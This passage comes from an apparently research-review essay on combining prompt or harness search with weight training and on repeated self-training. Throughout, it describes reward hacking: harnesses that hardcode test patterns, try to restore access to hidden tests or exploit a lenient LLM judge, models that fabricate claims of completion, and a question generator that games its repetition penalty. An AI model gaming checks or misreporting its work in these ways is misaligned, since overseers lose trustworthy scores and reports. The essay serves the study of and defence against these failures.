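The third row is a control that searches only over prompts and keeps WHALE's schedule and training method. Kim and colleagues call it Fast-Slow Training, but they replaced that method's reinforcement learning and prompt optimiser, so the row doesn't measure the original. The starting harness for question answering had some limits that a prompt can't change, such as returning one passage of at most 200 tokens per search and stopping after two turns. Those limits don't explain why the control did worse than training the weights alone.

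In mathematics, the prompt search worked better after the weights had been trained. With the original weights, a search raised the share of responses with a readable final answer by 0.63 points in 46,080 attempts. After the first weight phase, a search raised it by 3.54 points in 4,608 attempts. The search might likewise be able to find an exploit only after the weights have changed, but nobody tested that here.

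### Longer phases and lower accuracy

The next table gives the best test accuracy for each schedule. In the one-pass runs, the model trained under the starting harness before a single long search.

| Training per round | Search iterations per round | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 epochs | 2 | 46.63% | 16.67% |
| 0.2 epochs | 6 | 50.09% | 28.33% |
| 0.6 epochs | 2 | 48.84% | 17.92% |
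| 0.6 epochs | 6 | 48.34% | 24.79% |
| 1.0 epochs | 10 | 45.93% | 24.79% |
| One pass | One pass | 43.02% | 15.63% |
| Patience rule | Patience rule | 52.82% | 26.46% |

With six search iterations, lengthening the weight phase from 0.2 to 0.6 epochs lowered accuracy from 50.09% to 48.34% in question answering and from 28.33% to 24.79% in mathematics. Lengthening both phases again lowered question answering to 45.93% and left mathematics unchanged. No alternating run extended the search alone beyond six iterations, so these results are mainly evidence against long weight phases. Extending the search from two to six iterations raised accuracy in three of four comparisons, by up to 11.66 points in mathematics.

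The evidence for the trend is stronger in question answering. The mathematics test has 60 competition problems, so eight attempts at each give 480 answers, and the drop from 28.33% to 24.79% is a difference of 17 answers. Across repeated attempts with the same model, either percentage has a standard error of up to 2 points, compared with at most 0.7 points for the 700 test questions in question answering. Kim and colleagues report one result per schedule, so the variation between training runs is unknown in both domains.

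### Overfitting to a partner or to the search tasks

One long pass per component scored 5.32 points lower than the main schedule in question answering and 9.16 points lower in mathematics. The main schedule passed the one-pass result with 29% as many attempts in question answering and 49% as many in mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to over-optimisation against a frozen counterpart, meaning that a component becomes too closely fitted to a partner that later changes. Training fits the weights to the starting harness, which the search then replaces.

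*CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can improve an agent's harness and weights together, reports a similar effect. Weights trained under an earlier harness scored below the untrained model, while weights retrained after a harness revision more than doubled the untrained model's score. This is evidence that weights adapt to the harness, which is one side of co-adaptation.

The long search in mathematics probably overfitted to its 256 search problems. Its training score kept rising over 60 iterations, but the resulting system scored only 0.21 points above the best weights-only checkpoint on the test set, which is one extra correct answer out of 480. The weights didn't change after this search, so an outdated harness can't explain the small gain.

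Such overfitting is common even when the weights never change. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite only if it scored higher on a reused set of tasks. The final score on this set exceeded accuracy on separate tasks by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 tasks, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256, the size of WHALE's search set.

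Keeping several harnesses in use might stop the weights from fitting any one of them too closely. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on software repairs with reinforcement learning while revising its harness. The model solved 28 of 110 test tasks when it trained with a changing population of harnesses, 21 when each revision replaced the only harness, and 22 when the harness never changed. Each result comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say the totals can't establish why the single-harness version did worse.

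### The run that destabilised

The shortest schedule, with 0.2 epochs and two search iterations per round, failed in mathematics. According to Kim and colleagues, the search accepted a harness that had scored well by chance, the model adapted to it, and the run became unstable and had to be stopped. Judging from the reported number of attempts, the run's best checkpoint came at the end of its eighth weight phase, so the search probably accepted that harness in its eighth phase or later. The same schedule reached 46.63% in question answering, where Kim and colleagues report no such failure.

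With only 256 single attempts per harness, a harness can easily win by luck. Suppose every harness has a true pass rate of 15%. The standard error of each score is then about 2.2 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of seven harnesses (six new ones and the incumbent) will score about 3 points too high on average. Kim and colleagues blame the short search for providing too little evidence, but more iterations add candidates without adding attempts per candidate. After six iterations there would be 19 harnesses, and the winner would score about 4 points too high. A longer search can still help because it gives Claude more chances to write a better harness that can beat the lucky ones.

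In the next weight phase, the model makes about 28,700 attempts under the adopted harness and trains on the correct ones. The following search scores the harness again, which removes the luck in the earlier attempts but not the effect of reusing the same 256 problems. By then, however, the model has learned to work with the harness, so even a mediocre one could legitimately win the second comparison. Training could therefore entrench a mistake that a repeat test would otherwise have corrected.

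This appears to be the closest published case of a selection error during search carrying over into the model's weights. In Hu and Tang's loops, a bad choice could affect later prompts but never the model. However, the causal explanation is Kim and colleagues' interpretation of one run, and they don't show the harness or its score, or describe how the model's outputs changed. A direct test would score the suspect harness on new problems, then repeat the training from the same weights with the previous harness.

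The accepted harness's advantage came from luck, not from exploiting the metric. It would tend to disappear on new problems, unlike the preamble's advantage in Wahi's compliance system, so a promotion rule such as REUSE would probably have rejected the harness. A fixed metric also favours the same exploit in every round, while chance errors need not favour the same behaviour twice.

### Stopping when the training score stalls

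Kim and colleagues also use the training signal to set the length of each phase. Under their patience rule, a weight phase lasts at least 0.2 epochs. It ends when the pass rate, averaged over the last 0.2 epochs, has gone another 0.2 epochs without a new high. A search phase lasts at least six iterations, including one to score the incoming harness, and ends after two consecutive iterations without a new best score.

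This rule gave the best result in question answering, 52.82%, which was 2.73 points above the best fixed schedule. It took 23% fewer attempts to get there than the main schedule needed for its own best. In mathematics it reached 26.46%, 1.67 points above the main schedule but 1.87 below the best fixed one, a difference of nine answers. The median weight phase lasted 0.24 epochs in question answering and 0.29 in mathematics, and the median search phase lasted seven iterations in both. Some phases ran much longer, up to 1.16 epochs or 13 iterations.

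The patience rule uses only training signals, and an exploit would raise those too. If the pass rate climbed as an exploit spread, as in the worked model, repeated new highs would keep extending the phase. Even small gains could extend it, because an improvement of any size counts and the average covers roughly 30,000 attempts, with a standard error of about 0.3 points. A weight phase could therefore run longest while an exploit was spreading. Engineers could instead end a phase when an independent measure stalls, though repeated use would gradually make that measure part of the selection process.

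WHALE also chooses its final checkpoint without an independent measure, returning the combination of weights and harness with the highest accuracy on the test set. The table gives the highest test score from each run, which makes all these figures somewhat optimistic, including those for the baselines.

In question answering, the best checkpoint came in round 17 with 0.2-epoch phases and six search iterations, but in round two with one-epoch phases. The published schedule curves plot the best accuracy so far, which can't fall, so they don't show whether accuracy declined after these peaks or whether any decline grew from round to round.

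### Looking for exploits in the harnesses

Kim and colleagues don't report any harness that gamed a check, but they don't describe an audit for one. The same check filters training data, scores harnesses and grades the test. In question answering, the judge's instructions are to reject answers that list several candidates or paste in a whole passage, which closes two obvious loopholes. But the judge is also told to accept a less specific date, such as "1962" when the reference is "September 10, 1962". A harness could exploit this by telling the model to give only the year, which would avoid errors in the day or month without making the answer more informative.

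Much of the improvement in question answering was probably real, because a measure that the judge doesn't determine also improved. With the original weights, harness search raised the share of attempts that retrieved a document containing the reference answer from 26.88% to 60.61%, and WHALE reached 65.41%. However, Kim and colleagues tracked how often the model answered correctly after retrieving such a document, and from the third round onwards the search phases held this rate back.

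The chess results show that a better score can reflect several kinds of change. Under the starting harness, 2,025 of 2,048 attempts at the test puzzles hit the response length limit, so a large part of the task was getting the model to commit to a move. The searched harness asks for at most three short lines of reasoning and labels legal moves that give check, capture a piece or deliver mate. The standard chess notation in the starting prompt already contained this information, but the labels make it easier to use. The labels count as help if the designers want a system that solves puzzles, but as a shortcut if they want a model that understands the position.

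One of the model's published solutions starts with the correct move but includes the false claim that it is the only check available. The harness's list labels two other moves as checks. This was a test attempt, but an identical training attempt would have passed the filter with the false claim intact, as in BetterTogether.

Other harness searches did produce exploits. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search for secure coding harnesses reached a perfect score on its 30 search tasks through reward hacking, and some harnesses had hardcoded the pattern of crashes in those tasks. Chen and colleagues ran a six-round search with fixed weights in which an automatic gate rejected all six proposals because they tried to restore access to hidden tests. In their earlier pilot with a smaller model and a reward that included an LLM judge, fabricated claims of completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten training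 steps. *HarnessX* (2026) points out that a harness can also include code that rewrites the model's outputs to match what the checker expects. Such an exploit could remain entirely in the harness, so testing the weights with a plain prompt would miss it.

WHALE's published results don't include KL divergence or a measure of diversity. The eight attempts per test item would be enough to compare average accuracy with the share of items solved at least once, but Kim and colleagues report only the average.

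## Fast-Slow Training: less drift, more dependence on the prompt

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) alternated prompt search with fine-tuning, a method they call Fast-Slow Training. On most of their tasks, the trained model stayed closer to its starting behaviour than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, reaching the same scores with up to 70% less KL divergence. However, the trained weights came to rely on the prompts, and the experiments measured scores and drift but not exploits.

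### Six training steps per round

The "fast weights" are the prompts, which are easy to change, and the "slow weights" are the model's parameters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), GEPA's web summary of the project, explains that ordinary training forces task-specific tricks and general reasoning into the same parameters. Keeping some of these tricks in the prompt should leave the parameters freer to learn other things. An exploit is also a task-specific trick, so it might stay in the prompt too.

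Each round starts with GEPA, the optimiser that revised P²O's templates. Here GPT-5.2 proposes small edits, and GEPA keeps a population of four or eight prompts. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps while the prompts stay fixed. A run of 1,100 steps contains about 180 rounds, roughly ten times as many as WHALE's longest reported run.

For each question, the model writes eight answers, divided equally among the prompts, and training compares all eight with one another. The prompts stay in the training examples, so by the earlier 1 − p calculation, training pushes only weakly on habits that the prompts already produce. This may be why the weights move less. The training objective has no penalty on KL divergence, so such a penalty can't be the reason.

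Repeating the prompt search during training gave higher accuracy than searching once beforehand. On CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of Python functions, accuracy was 41.4% with reinforcement learning alone, 41.5% with one prompt search beforehand and 43.7% with Fast-Slow Training. On HoVer-hard, where the model writes search queries to check factual claims, the corresponding figures were 19.7%, 19.3% and 22.9%. Using a whole run's search budget before training still gave lower accuracy than Fast-Slow Training. Lengthening the weight phase from 6 to 48 steps lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on CodeIO and 2.5 on HoVer-hard, much as longer weight phases did in WHALE.

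As in BetterTogether, prompt search can also make rare successes common enough to train on. On a path-finding puzzle, the untrained model solved none of 50 problems in 16 attempts each. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, while Fast-Slow Training began to succeed around step 50.

### Less drift at the same score

Tiwari and colleagues measured the average per-token KL divergence from the original model and compared the two methods at equal scores. Fast-Slow Training produced less drift on CodeIO, HoVer and a set of multiple-choice physics questions. With a 32-billion-parameter model on HoVer-hard, its KL divergence was 78% lower.

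Mathematics was the exception, with nearly identical KL at each score. For this task, Tiwari and colleagues started with a different model, which they had fine-tuned themselves and which followed instructions less well. They think it couldn't make much use of the evolved prompts, and almost all of its improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the weights. They did not repeat the experiment with a model that followed instructions better, so this explanation is untested.

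Much of the KL reduction elsewhere may reflect shorter training. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, Fast-Slow Training matched reinforcement learning's best score in a third as many steps. If KL grows in proportion to steps, that alone would cut it by 67%. If it grows with the square of steps, as Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cut would be 89%. The 32-billion-parameter model needed half as many steps, which would cut KL by 50% or 75% under the same two assumptions. In mathematics, Fast-Slow Training needed about 29% fewer steps but did not reduce KL, so the average step must have moved the weights slightly further.

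These results are good evidence that alternation need not cause more drift for the same improvement. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because Tiwari and colleagues plot KL against the score rather than the number of rounds.

### A medical rubric without an independent check

The metric is easiest to game when an LLM judge applies a rubric. Tiwari and colleagues tested one such task, in which GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions that each had their own rubric. After 500 steps, OLMo-3-7B scored 77.9% with Fast-Slow Training and 74.6% with reinforcement learning alone. Its KL divergence after the same number of steps was only 17% lower with Fast-Slow Training, at 0.059 nats per token compared with 0.071. A second model, Qwen3-4B, scored higher with Fast-Slow Training than with reinforcement learning alone, and its weights moved about a third as far.

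The same judge scored the answers to the 256 test questions, and the paper reports no independent measure. OLMo's extra 3.3 points could therefore reflect better medical answers or answers that suit GPT-4o-mini. OLMo's two curves separated only after about 300 steps. A second judge is most important for late gains like these, because the two judges' scores in Yang and colleagues' medical experiment moved in opposite directions only after about 240 steps. Tiwari and colleagues print the evolved prompts for four other tasks but not for this one, where a prompt would be most likely to include an instruction aimed at the judge.

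The low KL divergence doesn't rule out an exploit either. On the medical task, Tiwari and colleagues measured scores with the evolved prompt but KL without it. The KL figure therefore omits the prompt's own effect and any learned behavior that appears only when the prompt is present. If training taught OLMo to exploit the judge in response to a particular instruction, the score could rise with little change in the measured KL.

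Even an exploit that appears without the prompt may need very little drift. If a medical answer averages 500 tokens, 0.059 nats per token is about 30 nats per answer. Raising the share of answers with a false claim from 1% to 60% requires a divergence of only about 2.1 nats per answer, and raising it from 20% to 60% requires 0.38. A method that cut the total from 30 nats to 9 would still allow more than enough divergence for either change. Limiting drift is less effective against exploits that are already common at the start.

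### Variety and later learning

Tiwari and colleagues credit the prompt population with keeping the model's outputs varied, but they publish little evidence for this. Their entropy curves cover only HoVer and compare Fast-Slow Training with a distillation variant, which trains the model without the prompt to match the next-token probabilities it would produce with the prompt. They describe entropy as healthy for both methods but show no curve for reinforcement learning alone.

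Success over several attempts is more informative. After training on mathematics and a final prompt search for each model, Fast-Slow Training beat reinforcement learning on the HMMT 2025 competition by 2.0 points in average success and by 6.7 points in the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. The larger second gap suggests that the model kept a wider range of solutions, although 6.7 points is only two problems if the test had 30.

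Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether earlier training made it harder to learn a new task. They trained models on mathematics or physics with either reinforcement learning or Fast-Slow Training, then trained all of them on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. Among the models first trained on mathematics, the reinforcement learning model fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the Fast-Slow Training model learned almost as well as one with no earlier training. The gap was smaller after physics, where the Fast-Slow Training model scored 24.2% at step 400 and the reinforcement learning model scored 19.9%.

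The larger contrast followed training on mathematics, where the two methods had drifted equally at the same score. Lower KL is therefore unlikely to explain it, unless the two models entered the second phase with different scores. In another experiment, which switched from HoVer to CodeIO and then to physics, reinforcement learning alone reached 20.4% on CodeIO, and adding a small KL penalty left it at 20.2%. One prompt search at each switch raised it to 34.2%, and Fast-Slow Training reached 40.6%. The prompts therefore seem to matter more for later learning than the low drift does. A model that learns new tasks more easily might also learn new exploits more easily.

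### Weights that need their prompt

Tiwari and colleagues also tested the trained weights with different prompts.

| Weights | Prompt at test time | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4% | 38.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Optimised after training | 19.3% | 39.3% |
| Fast-Slow Training | Original | 11.6% | 25.1% |
| Fast-Slow Training | Optimised for the untrained model | 17.9% | Not reported |
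| Fast-Slow Training | Evolved during training | 21.2% | 43.1% |

On CodeIO, removing the evolved prompt lowered the model's score by 18 points. It then scored 13 points below the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and only slightly above the untrained model, which scored 22.8% in a separate evaluation. This also helps explain the low drift, since a model that behaves almost like the original under a plain prompt should have a low KL divergence from it under that prompt.

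On HoVer-hard, replacing the evolved prompt with one optimised for the untrained model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%, a loss of about 58 correct answers out of 1,768. That prompt still recovered about two thirds of the accuracy the model lost under the original prompt. The trained model's accuracy therefore depends partly on good instructions in general and partly on the particular ones it trained with.

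The weights seem to depend on the prompt more than the prompt depends on the weights. The evolved HoVer-hard prompt raised the untrained model's score to 10.6%, about the same as the 10.1% from a prompt optimised for that model, although the two evaluations differed slightly. A prompt closely fitted to the new weights should have worked less well on the old ones.

The two tasks also differ in how much combining the prompt and the trained weights adds beyond their separate gains. On HoVer-hard, the untrained model scored 2.6%, the evolved prompt alone added 8.0 points, and the trained weights alone added 9.0. Adding both gains to the baseline gives 19.6%, close to the 21.2% that Tiwari and colleagues measured for the combination. On CodeIO, a prompt optimised for the untrained model added 7.4 points and the trained weights alone added 2.3, which would give 32.5%. The combination scored 43.1%,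 which suggests that much of what the weights learned on CodeIO works only with the right prompt.

### Removing an exploit by editing the prompt

This dependence suggests that some exploits would be easier to remove, though no experiment has tested how it affects them. Suppose an evolved prompt tells the code reviewer to write "I have verified every code path". If that instruction is present throughout training, training does little to teach the model to write the line without it. Deleting the instruction would then probably remove most of the false claims, unlike in a pipeline that trains without the prompt.

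Engineers would do better to delete only the instruction that exploits the metric than to restore the original prompt. On CodeIO, restoring it would also have removed most of the model's real improvement. Deleting the instruction could still lower the score in two ways, by removing the exploit and by giving the model a prompt less like those it was trained with. Only an independent measure could distinguish these two effects. The next prompt search might also put the instruction back.

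An exploit can also depend on the prompt without appearing in its text. For example, the reviewer might have learned to invent test results whenever the prompt asks for a thorough review. That request looks harmless, so an engineer reading the prompt would leave it in. Engineers would have to check reviews written under the evolved prompts to find this exploit, because a test under the bare prompt could also miss it.

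The published prompt evolved for physics includes an instruction to "infer the intended quantity from the answer units and option magnitudes" when a question omits information. This is a sensible way to pass a multiple-choice exam, but it is an exploit if the designers want a model that solves physics problems. The published mathematics prompt, by contrast, includes an instruction not to guess values from a missing diagram. An auditor could find and delete the physics instruction, although it is in a prompt of several hundred words.

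The distillation variant would lose this advantage. It moves the prompt's effect into the weights using an objective that contains no reward, so it would copy a false claim as readily as a useful strategy. On HoVer, it scored higher than the prompt alone but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training.

### Several prompts at once

Training under several prompts might keep the weights from fitting any one of them too closely, including one that contains an exploit. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use three prompts at a time for this reason. The model generates five answers to each problem under each prompt. A fixed reference model then revises the best-performing prompt based on its successes and failures, producing a new prompt. Ratings from TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in games, help determine which prompts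 the next iteration uses.

Zhang and colleagues' weight update compares each answer only with others written under the same prompt, while Fast-Slow Training also compares answers across prompts. This affects how exploits reach the weights. If a prompt made every answer pass by using an exploit, those answers would all score the same under Zhang and colleagues' method and would not change the weights. The prompt would still rank highest, and its instructions would carry over to later prompts. In Fast-Slow Training, the same answers would score higher than those from less successful prompts, so the update would also reinforce the exploit in the weights.

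The method improved accuracy on every task. DeepSeek-v3.1, trained on past problems from the AIME mathematics competition and tested on the harder BeyondAIME set, scored 38.8% with reinforcement learning alone and 45.1% when prompts evolved as well. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 39.2% when given as many answers per problem as the full method. Three repeats of the full method averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On a search task with gpt-oss-120b, the score rose from 44.2% to 48.6%. Most of the other results come from single runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no measurements of drift or exploits.

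They state that the weights do not overfit to any particular prompt, but they infer this from the design and report no test with unfamiliar prompts. They also acknowledge that the trained model needs its evolved prompts to perform best. Tiwari and colleagues come closer to a test on HoVer-hard, where their model trained under eight prompts at a time and still lost 3.3 points with a prompt from outside the population. The eight prompts may have been too similar to prevent the drop, since GEPA builds them from a common starting prompt through small edits.

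Larger populations did not steadily improve accuracy either. On HoVer-hard, Fast-Slow Training scored 20.8% with one prompt, 19.8% with four and 21.9% with eight. A more basic weakness, for exploits, is that all prompts in a population are scored on the same metric. GEPA can keep a prompt because it scores best on a few questions, even if it does so through an exploit. The population may also keep prompts that do better on other questions without exploiting the metric, and engineers could compare the outputs of the two kinds.

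False instructions survived in the prompts that Zhang and colleagues evolved. One gave a formula for the largest integer that divides every value of a polynomial. For the product of four consecutive integers, the formula gives only two factors of 2, but there are always at least three. Zhang and colleagues could identify and correct the rule because it was written in the prompt. They consider such rules helpful even when the rules are not always true, but the score alone doesn't show whether a rule is a useful approximation or a harmless error.

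The evolved instructions also changed how the model presented its work. One correct solution ends with a section called "Verification with principles", which lists two of the prompt's principles and explains how the solution used them but does not check the answer. The mathematics metric depends only on the final answer, so this section did not affect the score, but a judge that looks for signs of checking might have rewarded it. The evolved prompt for the search task includes instructions to predict the answer and put it in the search query. The model should then mark a result as verified only if it contains the predicted phrase and comes from an approved kind of website, but neither condition requires the result to answer the question.

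## Repeated self-training on a fixed reward

Repeated fine-tuning can damage a model without any prompt search, as BetterTogether's second weight phase did on GSM8K. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) trained models to write code over repeated rounds against the same automatic grader. First-attempt success rose within tens of training steps and then fell, in one run from 81% to almost zero. This failure differs from an exploit, which would have kept the grader's score high.

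### Ten rounds against a code grader

Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive-programming problems in Python. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the grader gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every unit test and 0 to the rest. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, then made each program more likely in proportion to its reward. Lin apparently did not subtract an average from the rewards, so failed programs would have contributed nothing to the update, and each step would have resembled rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the programs that passed.

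The fall to almost zero occurred in a single 200-step run of the larger model, which started at 25% and peaked around step 50. The main experiments instead used ten rounds of 20 steps, each continuing from an earlier round's weights. The table gives average first-attempt success after the tenth round.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% | 11.8% |
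| REINFORCE with a check between rounds | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | 6.8% | 20.7% |
| GRPO with early stopping | Not reported | 17.0% |

The check between rounds compares a round's final score with its best score, carries the best weights forward and shortens the next round if the score collapsed. Early stopping also carries the best weights forward, and it limits the next round to three more steps than the last round took to reach its peak.

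The check helped the smaller model in four of five runs, while early stopping and GRPO seem to have helped the larger one more. But each early-stopping figure for the larger model comes from only three runs. When Lin combined early stopping with GRPO, two runs beat plain GRPO by about three points, but the third dropped to 0% in the last round after ending the previous two rounds above 30%. No method's average reached the 25.0% that Lin reports for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

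Penalising drift did not help either. In a separate test with three rounds of 50 steps, Lin penalised KL divergence from a reference model. The penalised runs scored 10% or less at the end of every round, while the run without a penalty scored 6%, 75% and 22%. Lin argues that the penalty did harm because it tied the model to the damaged weights from the previous round. That can't explain the first round, when the reference was the original model and the penalised runs still ended at 7% or lower.

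The paper also describes one of these penalties as similar to elastic weight consolidation, a method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. But the penalty in the experiment applied to outputs, so Lin did not test whether penalizing changes to the weights would help.

### How much of the fall is real

The scores in the KL test are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Each round started from the weights the previous round produced, yet in five of the six transitions the score jumped by 49 to 65 points with no training in between. According to the paper's appendix, each step's score is the share of 16 programs that passed on one randomly chosen problem. A low final score may therefore mean only that the last problem was hard.

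Chance could also account for the average fall within the 20-step rounds. Under REINFORCE, the larger model's best score in a round was on average 17.6 points higher than its last. With 16 programs per step, a model that never changed and solved every problem 20% of the time would show an average gap of about 20 points over 20 steps. Lin describes the collapse as a cliff because 78% of the fall typically came in a single step, but scores from unrelated problems would jump in the same way. Some published scores aren't multiples of one sixteenth, so they must be averages over more than one problem, which leaves the amount of noise uncertain.

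Lin also restarted training from different points in the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the model restarted from the peak scored 81% and the one restarted from step 150 scored 0%, which Lin takes as proof that the choice of checkpoint matters enormously. Averaged over all 20 steps, however, their scores were 27% and 24%.

Evaluations on held-out problems don't show whether five rounds of plain REINFORCE halved the larger model's ability or improved it considerably. After those rounds, the model averaged 12.3% on one set of problems and 41.5% on another. The second set wasn't easier for an untrained model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 37.7% on the first and 34.2% on the second.

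The damage did not appear to accelerate in the ten-round runs. Under REINFORCE, average success at the end of each round ranged from 11% to 23% with no clear trend, starting at 19% and finishing at 15%.

### Over-optimisation or unstable training

Lin attributes the decline to over-optimisation within a single task. Early training strengthens the model's existing useful habits. Further training then narrows it to brittle patterns that happened to earn reward, and it loses variety and general coding ability. Unlike the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, this case involved only one score, which fell.

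The results don't show that the model exploited the grader. During the climb to 81%, it could have learned to write programs that satisfied the particular unit tests, which would have kept the score up, but Lin reports no audit of the programs that passed. Lin also claims that training on one score quietly damages other abilities. The tests on C++ problems can't show this, because they include no result for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and every model scored about 0% on prompts in languages other than English.

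Alternatively, the training may simply have been unstable. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, take Lin's result as evidence that optimisation dynamics alone can cause collapse, even when the reward is sound. The set-up makes this plausible. If each update used programs from only one problem, it would have been very noisy. And if all 16 programs passed, REINFORCE without subtracting the average reward would still have made those 16 more likely. These updates cancel out over many batches, but each batch moves the weights at random, and enough random moves can remove variety that the reward never penalised. GRPO makes no change when all the rewards are equal, which may be why the larger model ended higher with it.

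If instability causes the collapse, a lower learning rate or more problems per step should prevent it. If over-optimisation is the cause, the collapse should return after enough training despite these changes, and the model should write less varied programs before its score falls. Lin did not measure variety or cleanly test step size, so the experiments can't decide between the two explanations. Instability seems the better one for now because it doesn't assume an unobserved loss of variety. A pilot model from another family, Gemma-3-4B, rose from 0% to 32.8% and fell back to 0% in a 20-step run, which fits either explanation.

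The paper also describes its data inconsistently. One passage lists rounds on different topics, from string manipulation to systems programming, with 50 training problems each, while an appendix describes a single pool of about 70,000 problems. If the topics did change, some of the losses between rounds could be ordinary forgetting.

### Self-play with a moving reward

In self-play, the reward changes as the model learns. R-Zero, a method from 2025, trains two copies of a model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them, and each round trains one and then the other. The Solver answers every question several times. If s is the share of its answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

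min(s, 1 − s) − repetition penalty

With eight answers, a question receives a reward of 0.5 before the penalty when four agree and nothing when all eight do. A question that received the maximum in round one may receive nothing by round three because the Solver has come to answer it consistently. The Solver receives a reward of 1 for giving the most common answer, correct or not. Nothing outside the two models checks the answers, so benchmarks with known answers provide an independent measure.

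In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their own version, which penalises repetition more effectively. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and method | Untrained | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
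| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The smaller model lost almost all of its gains from R-Zero, while the larger one lost less than a third. Li and colleagues trace the decline to the repetition penalty, which groups questions from the same batch by shared wording and penalizes each one according to the size of its group. The Challenger can avoid the penalty by reusing questions from earlier rounds or by changing the story around the same calculation, such as turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

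The Challenger's repetition penalty fell steadily even as its questions became more repetitive. GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones and judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% later. This is a measured exploit, although it affects only one term of the reward.

R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions and penalises new ones that are too similar to any single old question or to the collection as a whole. A coding model turns each question into a short program that solves it, and the method compares these programs instead of the wording. Each round also mixes old questions into the Solver's training. The share of new questions that repeated earlier ones fell only from 59% to 53%. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 52.6 with the full method, 49.6 without the memory (both the penalties and the reuse of old questions), and 50.5 without the program comparison.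 Both partial versions scored well above R-Zero's 42.9, so either the memory or the program comparison seems enough to prevent most of the decline over five rounds.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found a different exploit in R-Zero. The variety of its questions, measured by the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The measure then recovered, but the questions became much longer, and a longer question contains more distinct pairs even if its content is not new. The questions also became harder for an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to answer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to length rather than deeper reasoning and call it reward hacking.

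Length could raise the Challenger's reward in two ways. Extra conditions give the Solver more chances to make a mistake, which moves its agreement towards one half, and extra words make two questions look less alike. However, Yu and colleagues don't compare questions of equal length, so they show only that length and difficulty rose together. Longer questions could also inflate their measure of variety, which wasn't used in training.

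R-Few adds a small amount of human data. The Challenger receives zero to five human-written examples each time it generates a question, and the Solver trains on human-written and generated questions of moderate difficulty. The examples come from 1% or 5% of a 232,000-question dataset (about 2,300 or 11,600 questions). Question length and variety stayed stable. On nine benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 before training, 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with R-Few using 1% of the human data, and 56.7 with R-Few using 5%.

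Some of R-Few's advantage may come from training the Solver on good questions. Yu and colleagues did not test a version that showed the examples to the Challenger but kept them out of the Solver's training. But they found that leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0, so the human data didn't account for all the improvement.

### When accuracy and variety part ways

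Wu and colleagues gave an early warning about such losses, which they called self-improvement reversal, in *Progress or Regress?* (2024). According to Lin's summary, repeated post-training on a model's own outputs or on preferences between them raised first-attempt accuracy but reduced the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar kinds of task. The training also favoured easy problems over hard ones.

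Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the loss for longer in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B and, at five points during the run, sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out mathematics problems. They also counted the different correct solutions the model found per problem and measured the entropy of its solution paths.

| Round | First-attempt success | Success within eight attempts | Path entropy | Different correct solutions |
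|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 1.89 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 1.91 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 1.85 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The pattern Wu and colleagues described, in which accuracy rises while variety falls, appeared only between rounds three and four, and the change was small enough to be noise. Both measures rose before then and fell afterwards. This suggests revising the 2024 account, at least for self-play, because falling variety may be an early stage of a decline that eventually reaches first-attempt accuracy too.

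The model's correct solutions also became more alike, which their smaller number doesn't explain. In eight attempts, the model averaged about 3.4 correct solutions at round four, of which 2.6 were different, and 2.3 at round 15, of which 1.4 were different. The fraction that were different fell, but with fewer correct solutions it should have risen if the model's range had stayed the same.

The losses accumulated without much acceleration. First-attempt success fell by about 1.2 points per round between rounds four and eight and by 1.3 between rounds eight and 15. The number of different correct solutions fell by 5% to 6% per round in both periods. The five checkpoints show no burst of faster decline, though a short one could have occurred between them.

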